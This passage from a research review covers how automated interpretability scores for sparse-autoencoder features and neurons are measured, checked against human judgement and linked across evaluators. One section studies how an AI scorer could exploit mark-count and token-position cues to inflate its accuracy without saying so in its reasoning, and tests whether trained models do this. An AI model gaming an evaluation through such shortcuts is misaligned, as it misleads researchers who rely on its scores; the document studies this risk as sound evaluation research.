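A stored run has twenty passages in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. In each active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's peak. Inactive passages have no activations, so in each one it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which fall below the 30% threshold and are not marked in active passages. Inactive passages therefore have more marks on average (3.6) than active ones (1.9). In one stored run for feature 24047, every inactive passage has two marks and every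 active passage has one, so counting marks is enough to classify all 25 passages correctly.

Chen's counting rule answers "no" when a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. It averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored runs. The language-model scorers that had read the explanations averaged 0.838 on the same runs (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B).

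The counting rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen gives it the number of marks on inactive passages, which the scorers don't get. A version without that number treats passages with the largest mark count in the run as inactive, and it scored 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, but then fixed it before a test on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the scorers 0.844. On 27 stored runs for Gemma 2 2B, the full counting rule scored 0.981 and the scorers 0.794. The version without the number scored 0.837 on those runs, but the interval for its lead over the scorers (−0.134 to +0.171) was too wide to show which did better.

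The position of the marks also reveals the correct answer. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the middle token in 91.3% of active passages. The marks in inactive passages come from a random generator that restarts from the same seed, and they almost never land in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in an inactive passage. A rule based on that position scores 0.978.

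The strength of the middle-token cue depends on the subject model. Neuronpedia's stored passages for Gemma 2 2B are 127 tokens long and a feature's activation can peak anywhere in them, so the same rule scores only 0.552 there. A scorer that used the middle token would gain on GPT-2 small but not on the larger Gemma model, making GPT-2's features look easier to explain. The counting cue varies less between subject models. When Chen rebuilt items in a common format for SAEs with 16,000 features, counting scored 0.957 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.953 for Gemma 2 9B. It varied more with dictionary width, falling to 0.925 for the 131,000-feature SAE on the 9B model.

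### Why a better scorer could gain from this

Neuronpedia's software puts five passages in each prompt. A capable model could notice that some have more marks than others and use that in its answers, perhaps without mentioning it in its reasoning. Its score would go up, and researchers would mistake it for a better judge of explanations. The risk is greater if the scorer was trained on such items, because training rewards right answers however the model gets them.

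Chen tested this with a small network of 22.7 million parameters, trained to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's short passages activate a feature. It scored a correlation of 0.526 on features outside its training set, and 0.438 (83% as much) when trained without explanations. The version trained with explanations dropped to 0.193 on passages that Chen cut at random positions. So most of its original score came from the passages and from where the peak activation tends to fall in them.

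However, when Chen blanked out the explanations at test time, the network trained with them kept only 12% of its score, well short of the half that Chen had set in advance as proof of a shortcut. The network may have failed only because a blank explanation was unlike anything in its training, so training a second network without explanations is the fairer comparison. These results don't show that Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator relied on such cues, since its training passages were different. But it gave the same descriptions far higher scores than an ordinary 70B model did, and training a copy without the descriptions would show how much of that lead depends on reading them.

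### Whether the existing scorers use the cues

A rule could exploit the marks, so Chen checked whether the language models did by comparing active passages within the same run. A scorer that relied on the count should reject active passages with as many marks as the inactive ones. But Llama 3.1 70B accepted them about as often as other active passages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted them 5 points more often.

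The middle-token cue is less clear. Gemini accepted active passages 24 points less often when they had no mark in the middle. Llama's difference was 4 points, which could be chance, although it grew to 9 points when Chen ran Llama again on the same passages. A feature that peaks away from the middle may be harder to judge, for instance because less of the text before it is visible, but that would not easily explain why Gemini's drop was so much bigger than Llama's on the same items.

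In a more direct test, Chen removed the cues by giving the inactive passages sets of marks copied from active ones, so that neither the number nor the position of the marks showed which passages were active. The counting rule fell to 0.499 and the middle-token rule to 0.494, while Llama's score fell by only 0.001. The marks therefore don't seem to explain the level of the Llama scores on Neuronpedia, even though a rule using only the marks would have scored higher.

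The score from Gemma 3 27B, which Chen used in place of the withdrawn Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose by 0.028 when the cues were removed, so the extra marks on inactive passages had, if anything, been misleading the model. A quarter of its answers didn't fit the required format, so this figure covers only 386 of the 500 features. Still, the increase is about as large as the published effect of widening a dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 features, and it came from a change to the test items that left another scorer's results unchanged.

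In the rerun, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 when Chen ran it locally on the original items, compared with 0.812 in Neuronpedia's stored runs on the same items. The prompts and sampling settings were meant to match, but the software that ran the model was different. The difference of 0.049 is nearly as large as the 0.052 between Gemini and Llama in the stored runs. Two papers could therefore name the same scorer, use the same explanations and passages, and still report scores about 0.05 apart.

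### Do the cues change any conclusions?

Chen tested published rankings for errors and found none, and does not claim that they are wrong. For 49 features of GPT-2 small, Chen compared simulation scores on Neuronpedia's short passages with scores on natural text cut at random positions. The simulator was Jev, the commercial model that picks from fixed answers. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. The short-passage scores correlated less strongly (0.512) with the performance of a rule based only on the middle token.

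This result is only weakly reassuring. In a follow-up, Chen added an artificial cue to half of the features and ran the same test 200 times, with no positive results. The cue had raised scores without changing their order much, so the test had little to detect. It is still unknown how well the test would detect a real reordering.

Chen could rescore only one published comparison, in which Gemma 2 9B's wide SAE scored 0.03 higher than its narrow one in fuzzing. A new run with the local Llama, with the cues in place, did not reproduce this advantage. The wide SAE scored 0.025 lower than the narrow one, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Removing the cues changed the gap by only 0.004, so they did not create the published advantage.

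Absolute scores varied with the test passages. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the natural ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the natural text. To find out why, Chen cut passages around the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways. Passages of 17 tokens scored 0.084 higher than passages of 64 tokens, while placing the peak in the middle made almost no difference (−0.006). Passage length therefore had a larger effect on simulation scores than the 0.07 change Paulo and colleagues found when they replaced Llama 8B with Claude as the scorer. Published studies also differ in passage length.

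The passages also affected how much better one explainer seemed than another. On Neuronpedia's short passages, explanations from GPT-4o mini, the stronger explainer, scored 0.098 higher than those from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On natural text the lead was about a third smaller, at 0.062, and could have been due to chance. With only 49 features, the difference between the two leads is also uncertain.

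### The same explanations with better and worse scorers

Giving a scorer the explanation of some other unit shows what it can score without useful information. Whatever remains must come from the passages, from the format or from luck. Chen ran this control alongside a comparison of simulators on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, all with GPT-4's original explanations and OpenAI's original passages:

| Simulator | Right explanation | Another neuron's explanation |
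|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 scores) | 0.160 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens in one pass | 0.125 | |
| Qwen3 8B, one question per token | 0.072 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one question per token | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Laya, 322M parameters | 0.012 | |
| Laya, 421M parameters | 0.000 | |

The floor is close to zero, so the differences in the middle column reflect how well each simulator used the explanations. The two Laya models, small open models that also choose among fixed answers, did no better with the right explanations than with wrong ones. An evaluator that weak would give every subject model the same score, and a researcher might conclude that a subject model's size has no effect on its interpretability.

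Llama 3.1 8B appears twice with the same weights, once answering a separate question for each token and once predicting all the activations in one pass. On the passages that both runs completed, it scored 0.057 lower with separate questions. That difference is larger than the 0.037 difference from replacing GPT-4 with Jev.

Chen also scored the 49 GPT-2 small features on natural text with two of these simulators. With shuffled explanations, Jev scored 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B, predicting in one pass, scored 0.019. Setting their scores with the right explanations beside those for GPT-2 XL shows what a change of simulator does to a gap:

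| Simulation score | GPT-2 small features | GPT-2 XL neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.197 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one pass | 0.194 | 0.125 | 0.069 |

The two sets of units differ in kind, in their explanations and in their passages, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of model size under either simulator. But the gap was roughly half as large with Llama, the weaker simulator, as with Jev. Llama's scores are closer to a fixed proportion of Jev's (59% in one set and 63% in the other) than to Jev's minus a constant. If that pattern held more widely, a stronger simulator would widen the gap between a small and a large subject model without reversing it, but two sets of units are far too few to rely on.

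In the detection test, Jev's balanced accuracy on 50 GPT-2 small features was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. The shuffled score is close to chance (0.5), as one would hope. Passages in a detection test contain no marks that Jev could count.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Scoring a shuffled explanation tests the scorer. Heap and colleagues replaced the subject model's learned weights with random ones to test what a high score implies about that model.

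The random networks were variants of the Pythia models described earlier. One had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, another did too but kept the trained word vectors, and a third used Pythia's published weights from before any training. A fourth, meant as a control, gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word had a stable representation. The control scored near chance, but the other random networks often scored about as well as trained ones.

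A random network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, and an SAE can find that vector. The SAE's features mostly fire on one token or a few, such as "Fest", "papers" or "tasks", and those are easy to explain. Features in the random networks stayed simple from layer to layer by the entropy measure described earlier, unlike those in trained networks. Only the trained networks had many features that were active on a wide range of tokens and still had good explanations, a difference that average scores don't show.

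The scores were arguably accurate as measures of the explanations. If a feature fires on "Fest" and the explanation leads a scorer to that word, the explanation is good regardless of what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues grant that SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. Their result is a reason not to treat a high average score as evidence that a network has learned concepts.

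The gap between trained and random networks depended on the size of the subject model. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues connect this with earlier work at Anthropic, where scores clearly separated trained from random networks, but in models with a single layer. Since random networks also score higher as they grow, a study of size could score a randomised copy of each subject model and report how far the trained one exceeds it. Larger Pythia models would compare less favourably on that measure than on raw scores.

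The evaluator might also affect the scores, but Heap and colleagues used only Llama 3.1 70B. Their printed examples suggest that its explanations could be better. One feature in a randomised Pythia 6.9B fired on the fragment "lat", and Llama described it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts". A stronger explainer would probably have named the fragment, which would raise the random network's score. It might also do better on the trained network's subtler features. It is hard to guess which network's score would rise more, and so whether the two would still nearly tie with a better evaluator.

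### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the subject model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions for rebuilding the activations. In their most successful baseline, each decoder direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction throughout training. GPT-4o mini described 200 features of Gemma 2 2B, then used each description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.88 for this baseline and 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same type.

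Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. But their baseline was only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, and detection scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, scores fell sharply, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

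The comparison also comes from a single run with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer, so we can't tell from it whether the two kinds of SAE would score so closely under another evaluator. Both averages were near 0.9, which left little room for them to differ. A stronger explainer might use distinctions that only the ordinary SAE's features support, and a test with inactive passages chosen to resemble the active ones would let those distinctions affect the score. Delisle and Tan's harder test, which used such passages, lowered average scores by 0.04 to 0.16.

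## Checking and linking scores from different evaluators

Controls that use shuffled explanations or random networks can show that a score means less than it seems to. When two evaluators disagree about the same units, these controls don't show which one is more accurate. Deciding that requires evidence from outside the usual explainer and scorer.

### Comparing scores with human judgement

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate explanations by reading one passage at a time and choosing among four statements, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The raters judged 700 passages across 81 features, about nine per feature, and each feature's rating was the average of its passage ratings.

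In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave people a task instead of a rating scale. A person reads five 32-token passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't, and picks out the intruder without anyone writing an explanation of the feature. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, and averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

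The table shows how closely each score agrees with the two kinds of human judgement. The first column gives rank correlations and the second gives ordinary correlations. For the second column, Paulo and Belrose scored fuzzing and detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Score | Human ratings, 81 features | Human intruder accuracy, 56 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
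| Simulation | 0.60 | |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | |
| Embedding | 0.32 | |

Fuzzing comes out ahead of detection both times. The lead is uncertain because, with 81 features, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.56 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.69 and roughly 0.43 to 0.72 for the correlation of 0.59. The format may also favour fuzzing, because people in the intruder task saw marked tokens, as fuzzing scorers do but detection scorers do not.

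Human ratings, like simulation, can also fail to penalize explanations that are too broad. The top statement only makes sense for passages in which the feature is active, and a broad explanation fits those passages perfectly well. In the earlier "stop" example, a rater who sees the word only after "don't" has no reason to mark down the broader explanation.

To calibrate an evaluator with human ratings, a researcher would need ratings for units from both a small and a large subject model. They could then check that units with the same rating get the same score in both models. The existing data don't allow this check, because Paulo and Belrose used one subject model, and Paulo and colleagues report one correlation for all 81 features.

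### Units with known answers

If researchers build the unit themselves, they know what its description ought to be. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions built for this purpose. Most work on numbers or strings, but 200 behave like neurons. Of these, 140 respond to words related to one concept, such as road transport, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. A language model, Vicuna-13B, produces the neuron's output, which is the probability that a word belongs to the concept. This output averaged 0.85 on words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 on unrelated words, so the neurons deviate slightly from their known descriptions.

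The researchers then asked four language models to work out what these functions do. One procedure gave the explainer ten example words, two of them related to the concept. Another gave it no examples but let it test words it chose. A third combined the two. The table gives the success rates. Guessing would succeed about one third of the time.

| Explainer | Examples only | Own tests only | Both |
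|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 0.08, 0.17 or 0.01, depending on the procedure. Testing an explainer against known answers therefore doesn't give a single measure of its strength that applies across studies, so the calibration has to use the same procedure as the study.

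FIND can also test a scorer on its own. Schwettmann and colleagues judge a description by giving it to a language model along with three inputs, one of which fits, and asking which one that is. If they supply the correct description, every mistake is the scorer's. They fine-tuned Vicuna-13B for this job, and it matched correct descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4 did. (It had trained on functions from the same benchmark, so it might lose that advantage on real neurons.)

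The most direct way to calibrate a scorer is to test it with descriptions known to be correct. If an old scorer is right 80% of the time on this test and a new one 95% of the time, a real unit that scores 0.80 with the old scorer may be perfectly well explained. The old scorer's results on real units can't reveal this, because a bad explanation and the scorer's own mistakes both lower the score.

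Even when the correct answer is known, evaluators still have to decide how strict the test should be. GPT-4's descriptions of string functions passed the three-way choice 82% of the time, but when GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the function exactly, it succeeded only 23% of the time.

Bills and colleagues had earlier tested explainers on "neuron puzzles" with known answers, using one person as a human baseline. Schwettmann and colleagues count 19 of these puzzles. With 19 puzzles and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 0.11, which is precise enough to identify a very poor explainer but not to detect a difference of 0.05 between two good ones.

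Built units may not resemble the units of a large model. An invented concept such as road transport is probably closer to an easy feature than to a subtle one. Schwettmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually did worse on complex functions than on simple ones, so researchers could therefore score a simple set and a complex set of built units with both the old and the new evaluator. If the upgrade helps much more with the complex set, it will probably also help more with whichever subject model has the more complex units.

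### High scores that did not hold up

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested what the explanations of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons predict. The explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of OpenAI's results.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. If the explanation is right, all 20 should activate the neuron. For the second, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

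Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. So about a third of the words that fit an explanation failed to activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated it did not fit. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday in one sentence but not on Thursday in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

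Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the same problem as in the "stop" example. A scoring set with only five random excerpts seldom includes one that would expose an explanation as too broad. If 1% of random excerpts would expose the mistake, about 95% of such sets will include none of them, and the score will not drop.

Two features of the study make the results look worse than they are. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, but all the neurons in the sample had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Even a good measure could show almost no correlation in such a narrow range, so the low correlation doesn't mean that a neuron scoring 0.8 is no better explained than one scoring 0.2. Huang and colleagues also counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, but OpenAI's explanations were based on the strongest activations, and many weak ones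 may have had other causes.

Even so, the study shows that an explanation can get a simulation score of 0.8 and still be rather inaccurate. Researchers could also use its method to calibrate scorers. For stored explanations, they can keep the test sentences fixed and check whether a score of 0.8 from one scorer corresponds to the same F1 as a 0.8 from another. New explanations need new test sentences, however, so the result depends on the model that writes those sentences. A more inventive model than GPT-3.5 would produce rarer cases, which would probably lower precision.

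A remedy that takes fewer resources is to put harder passages into the ordinary tests. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that do not activate a feature but resemble sentences that do. They report that these sentences show explanations to be too broad. An anchor set should include some of them, because two scorers that agree on easy passages may disagree on harder ones.

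### Scores with less language-model judgement

Another response to the evaluator problem is to take the language model out of one or both roles. Something else then decides the score.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used no language model for either explaining or scoring. They wanted to measure precision but considered it far too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they adapted Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method whose explanations are token patterns that can be scored by string matching. N2G starts from a passage that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding and puts a wildcard in the pattern wherever the feature stays active. The researchers used up to 16 activating passages to build the patterns and another 16 to measure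 recall. One of their printed examples has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

An N2G score would be the same in ten years, unlike any score in the earlier sections that relies on a company's model. But N2G measures how well a short string can capture a feature, and Gao and colleagues say it captures only very simple patterns. If larger subject models have more features that depend on meaning, their N2G scores will fall even if those features are clear to a reader. The scores also depend on how often features fire. In an SAE with 2,048 features, 512 of them active at a time, the features were easy to explain on average because many were active so often.

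Embedding scoring keeps the language model as explainer but uses a small embedding model, which compares texts, as the scorer. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features this way costs about $50, less than a tenth of the price of fuzzing with Llama 70B. The score depends on how the embedding model measures similarity, which is mostly by topic. For example, one feature fires on the word "plus" in sentences about unrelated things. Its explanation, about conjunctions and logical operators, scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. Another explanation, about words for movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding because the passages mentioned movement, but only 0.04 on simulation because the simulator picked the wrong words. The low correlation between embedding scores and human ratings (0.32) fits this pattern. Embedding scores are fine for a first sorting of explanations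 but unsuitable for comparing a model that has many topic features with one that has few.

Paulo and Belrose removed the explanation and also had language models do the intruder task. This eliminates the variation that comes from the choice of explainer, but it makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to find the pattern in four passages by itself, as an explainer would.

| Judge | Correlation with human accuracy |
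|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The four stronger judges agreed with one another at 0.85 to 0.91. Llama 8B found the intruder 27% of the time, barely above chance, on features where people averaged 65%. A judge that weak would make every subject model look equally hard to interpret. Intruder detection scores therefore still depend on the evaluator's strength, perhaps more than detection scores do.

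The marks might also reveal the intruder. Paulo and Belrose note that features often fire on several adjacent tokens, whereas the intruder's marks fall at random. Chen found that a similar rule, which answers "yes" when a passage's marks form one unbroken span, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.924 on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 fuzzing runs and 0.730 on its Gemma runs. Nobody seems to have tried it on intruder items. The human judges could have used the same clue, so their agreement with the models doesn't rule out that the models relied on it.

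Paulo and Belrose's last method uses an embedding model with 22 million parameters, without an explanation or a large judge, to check whether passages that activate a feature resemble one another more than they resemble other passages. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder accuracy. They attribute the low correlation to the model's small size and to its attending to the whole passage instead of focusing on the marked token.

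None of these can replace the usual scores, but unlike an evolving evaluator, N2G and the embedding scores can be kept fixed indefinitely at almost no cost. If a new evaluator gives a subject model higher scores while the model's N2G and embedding scores stay the same, the increase probably comes from the evaluator rather than from a change in the units or passages.

### Linking two evaluators with an anchor set

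External checks show how good an evaluator is. Comparing scores from an old paper with scores from a new one requires converting the old scale to the new, and the anchor set provides that conversion.

Suppose one paper scored a subject model of 2 billion parameters with an old evaluator and reported an average of 0.300. A later paper scored a model of 30 billion with a new evaluator and reported 0.330. A research group keeps an anchor set of 400 units from a 1-billion-parameter model and 400 from a 70-billion-parameter one, with the test passages stored alongside, and scores all 800 units with both evaluators. For each unit $i$ it calculates the shift

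$$d_i = S_{\text{new}}(u_i) - S_{\text{old}}(u_i),$$

and then the average shift for each subject model, $\bar d_{\text{small}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{large}}$. The question is whether these two agree, so the quantity to test is their difference:

$$D = \bar d_{\text{large}} - \bar d_{\text{small}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{small}}^2}{n_{\text{small}}} + \frac{s_{\text{large}}^2}{n_{\text{large}}}} ,$$

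where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $n$ the number of units. Before scoring anything, the group decides how much disagreement it can tolerate, say 0.02. It will apply a correction only if the whole 95% interval for $D$ lies between −0.02 and +0.02.

The table gives two invented outcomes. In both, the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.10, so each average shift is accurate to about ±0.010 and $D$ to about ±0.014.

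| Invented anchor scores | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: 1B model | 0.310 | 0.370 | +0.060 |
| Success: 70B model | 0.270 | 0.334 | +0.064 |
| Failure: 1B model | 0.310 | 0.330 | +0.020 |
| Failure: 70B model | 0.270 | 0.360 | +0.090 |

In the successful case $D$ is 0.004, with an interval from −0.010 to +0.018, which is inside the limits. The group can use the average shift of 0.062. On the new scale, the 2B model's score becomes 0.362, and the gap between the two published models is

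$$0.330 - 0.362 = -0.032 .$$

The larger model looked easier to explain by 0.030 in the raw scores, but after the correction it looks harder by about the same amount. If each paper scored 500 units with a standard deviation of 0.20, the uncertainty of the gap, including that of the shift, is about ±0.026. The larger model is probably harder for this evaluator, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

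In the failed case, $D$ is 0.070, with an interval from 0.056 to 0.084. The 2B model's shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.020 to 0.090, so the gap could be anywhere from +0.010 to −0.060. Averaging the two shifts would give a gap of −0.025, but there is no justification for averaging them. Interpolating a shift for 2B from the 1B and 70B models wouldn't help much either, because two sizes aren't enough to show whether the shift grows steadily. The group needs to score a sample of the 2B model's own units with the new evaluator. Until then, it can report the gap between the 1B and 70B models under each evaluator, which is −0.040 with the old one and +0.030 with the new one.

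A small anchor set leads to a third outcome, an inconclusive result. With 50 units per model and the same shifts as in the successful case, the interval for $D$ runs from −0.035 to +0.043. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the group hasn't shown that the shifts agree. Even if they agreed exactly, the group would need about 190 units per model to bring the interval within ±0.02.

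The calculation assumes that only the evaluator changed. Both evaluators must score the same passages, because a new sample of passages can change average scores far more than upgrading the evaluator does. Storing the activations is also safer than recomputing them. When Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages without the special token that marks the start of a text, their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.082, compared with 0.978 with the token included.

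The units must also be of the same kind as those in the papers, since a shift measured on neurons may not hold for SAE features. SAEs are difficult to match across models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

At the prices given earlier, fuzzing all 800 units with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $50, and simulating them token by token costs about $1,750.

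### Would a calibration curve do better?

The simplest way to convert one evaluator's scores to another's scale is to add the same constant to every score. EleutherAI suggested a calibration curve instead but didn't fit one, and neither did any of the later studies described here.

The detection quartiles that Paulo and colleagues published for Llama 70B and Claude allow a crude link between the two models' scores. Claude's lower quartile is 0.05 below Llama's and its upper quartile is 0.02 above, so adding a constant to Llama's scores would not match both. Matching quartiles only aligns the two distributions, and doesn't show what score Claude would give a particular feature.

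A single curve can sometimes convert old scores to new ones even when the average shift differs between subject models. Suppose every unit's new score is 0.10 plus 0.8 times its old one. A small model averaging 0.30 then rises by 0.04 and a large one averaging 0.20 rises by 0.06, but the same line converts both correctly. When the shifts differ, the next step is therefore to fit the curve separately for each subject model and check whether the two curves coincide.

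Noise complicates this comparison. Suppose 80% of the variance in old scores reflects lasting differences between units and the rest is noise. A unit that scored 0.30 is average for the small model, so its expected retest score is also 0.30. In the large model, the same score is 0.10 above average, partly because of noise, so the expected retest score is $0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.28$. The curves would differ by 0.02 at this score even if the new evaluator were identical to the old one. Averaging each anchor unit's scores over several sets of passages reduces the problem.

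### What papers should report

Van der Ben and colleagues include a stability check with their reporting checklist. The researcher repeats the scoring several times, changing one thing between runs (by default, the random draw of passages), and calculates two numbers. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) should be at least 0.5. The overlap between two runs' top-ranked features, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, should be at least twice what chance would produce.

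This suits a researcher who wants to pick out good features, but it is less suited to comparing subject models. In van der Ben and colleagues' data, the simulation ICC across draws was about zero, yet the gap between their two models varied far less than the scores did. A paper about model size should therefore report the gap on each draw, whatever the ICC.

Chen makes four recommendations about the test items. Beside each score, researchers should report the best result that a rule can get on the same items without using the explanation. They should also cut passages at random positions, mark inactive passages in the same way as active ones, and report the within-passage part of a simulation score. When comparing model sizes, they should report the rule's result separately for each subject model, because a cue can be strong in one model's passages and nearly absent from another's.

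Papers should also publish the explanations, passages, marks and individual answers behind their scores. Chen could recalculate balanced accuracy for a thousand old fuzzing runs because Neuronpedia had stored every answer. It hadn't stored which tokens were marked, and reconstructing the marks meant finding and running the right version of the software. If all this data is published, anyone can later run a new scorer on the old items or use them in an anchor set. Storing the data requires little beyond disk space, although the licences on some text collections may forbid republishing the passages.

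### Keeping one scorer fixed

Using the same open-weight scorer for years removes most of the need to link scores. Schwettmann and colleagues released their fine-tuned Vicuna for this reason, citing the cost of company-hosted models and the difficulty of repeating results once a version is withdrawn. The software, prompt and numerical precision also have to stay the same. Chen's local copy of Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.05 higher than the stored runs on the same items.

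However, a frozen scorer becomes outdated as explainers improve. Take the earlier feature that fires on "to" only before a destination, and suppose the frozen simulator is too weak to use that condition. It predicts an activation of 8 for every "to" whether the explanation is "the word 'to'" or "the word 'to' before the name of a place", so both explanations score 0.41. With a current simulator, the second would score 1. As explainers get better at noticing such conditions, the frozen scorer will miss more of their improvement. If large subject models have more units of this kind, the frozen scorer will make them look harder to explain than they are, and this error will grow each year even though the scores remain perfectly reproducible.

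To check whether the frozen scorer has fallen too far behind current models, the anchor set could include some units built to have known answers. Each would have a correct description and a slightly too broad one, tested on passages where the two predict different activations. Once current models easily distinguish the two descriptions and the frozen scorer doesn't, its scores no longer provide much information about subtle units.

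Always using the newest model gives the best available measurement of each unit, but every upgrade requires a new link, and errors build up along the chain. If each link passes the test above with an undetected disagreement of up to 0.02, four upgrades in a row could leave 0.08 undetected, more than most of the measured gaps between model sizes. Running both the frozen and the current scorer on every study avoids this buildup but roughly doubles the amount of scoring. The frozen scorer keeps results comparable over time, the current one shows what the frozen one is missing, and researchers can link each new scorer directly to the frozen one instead of to its predecessor.
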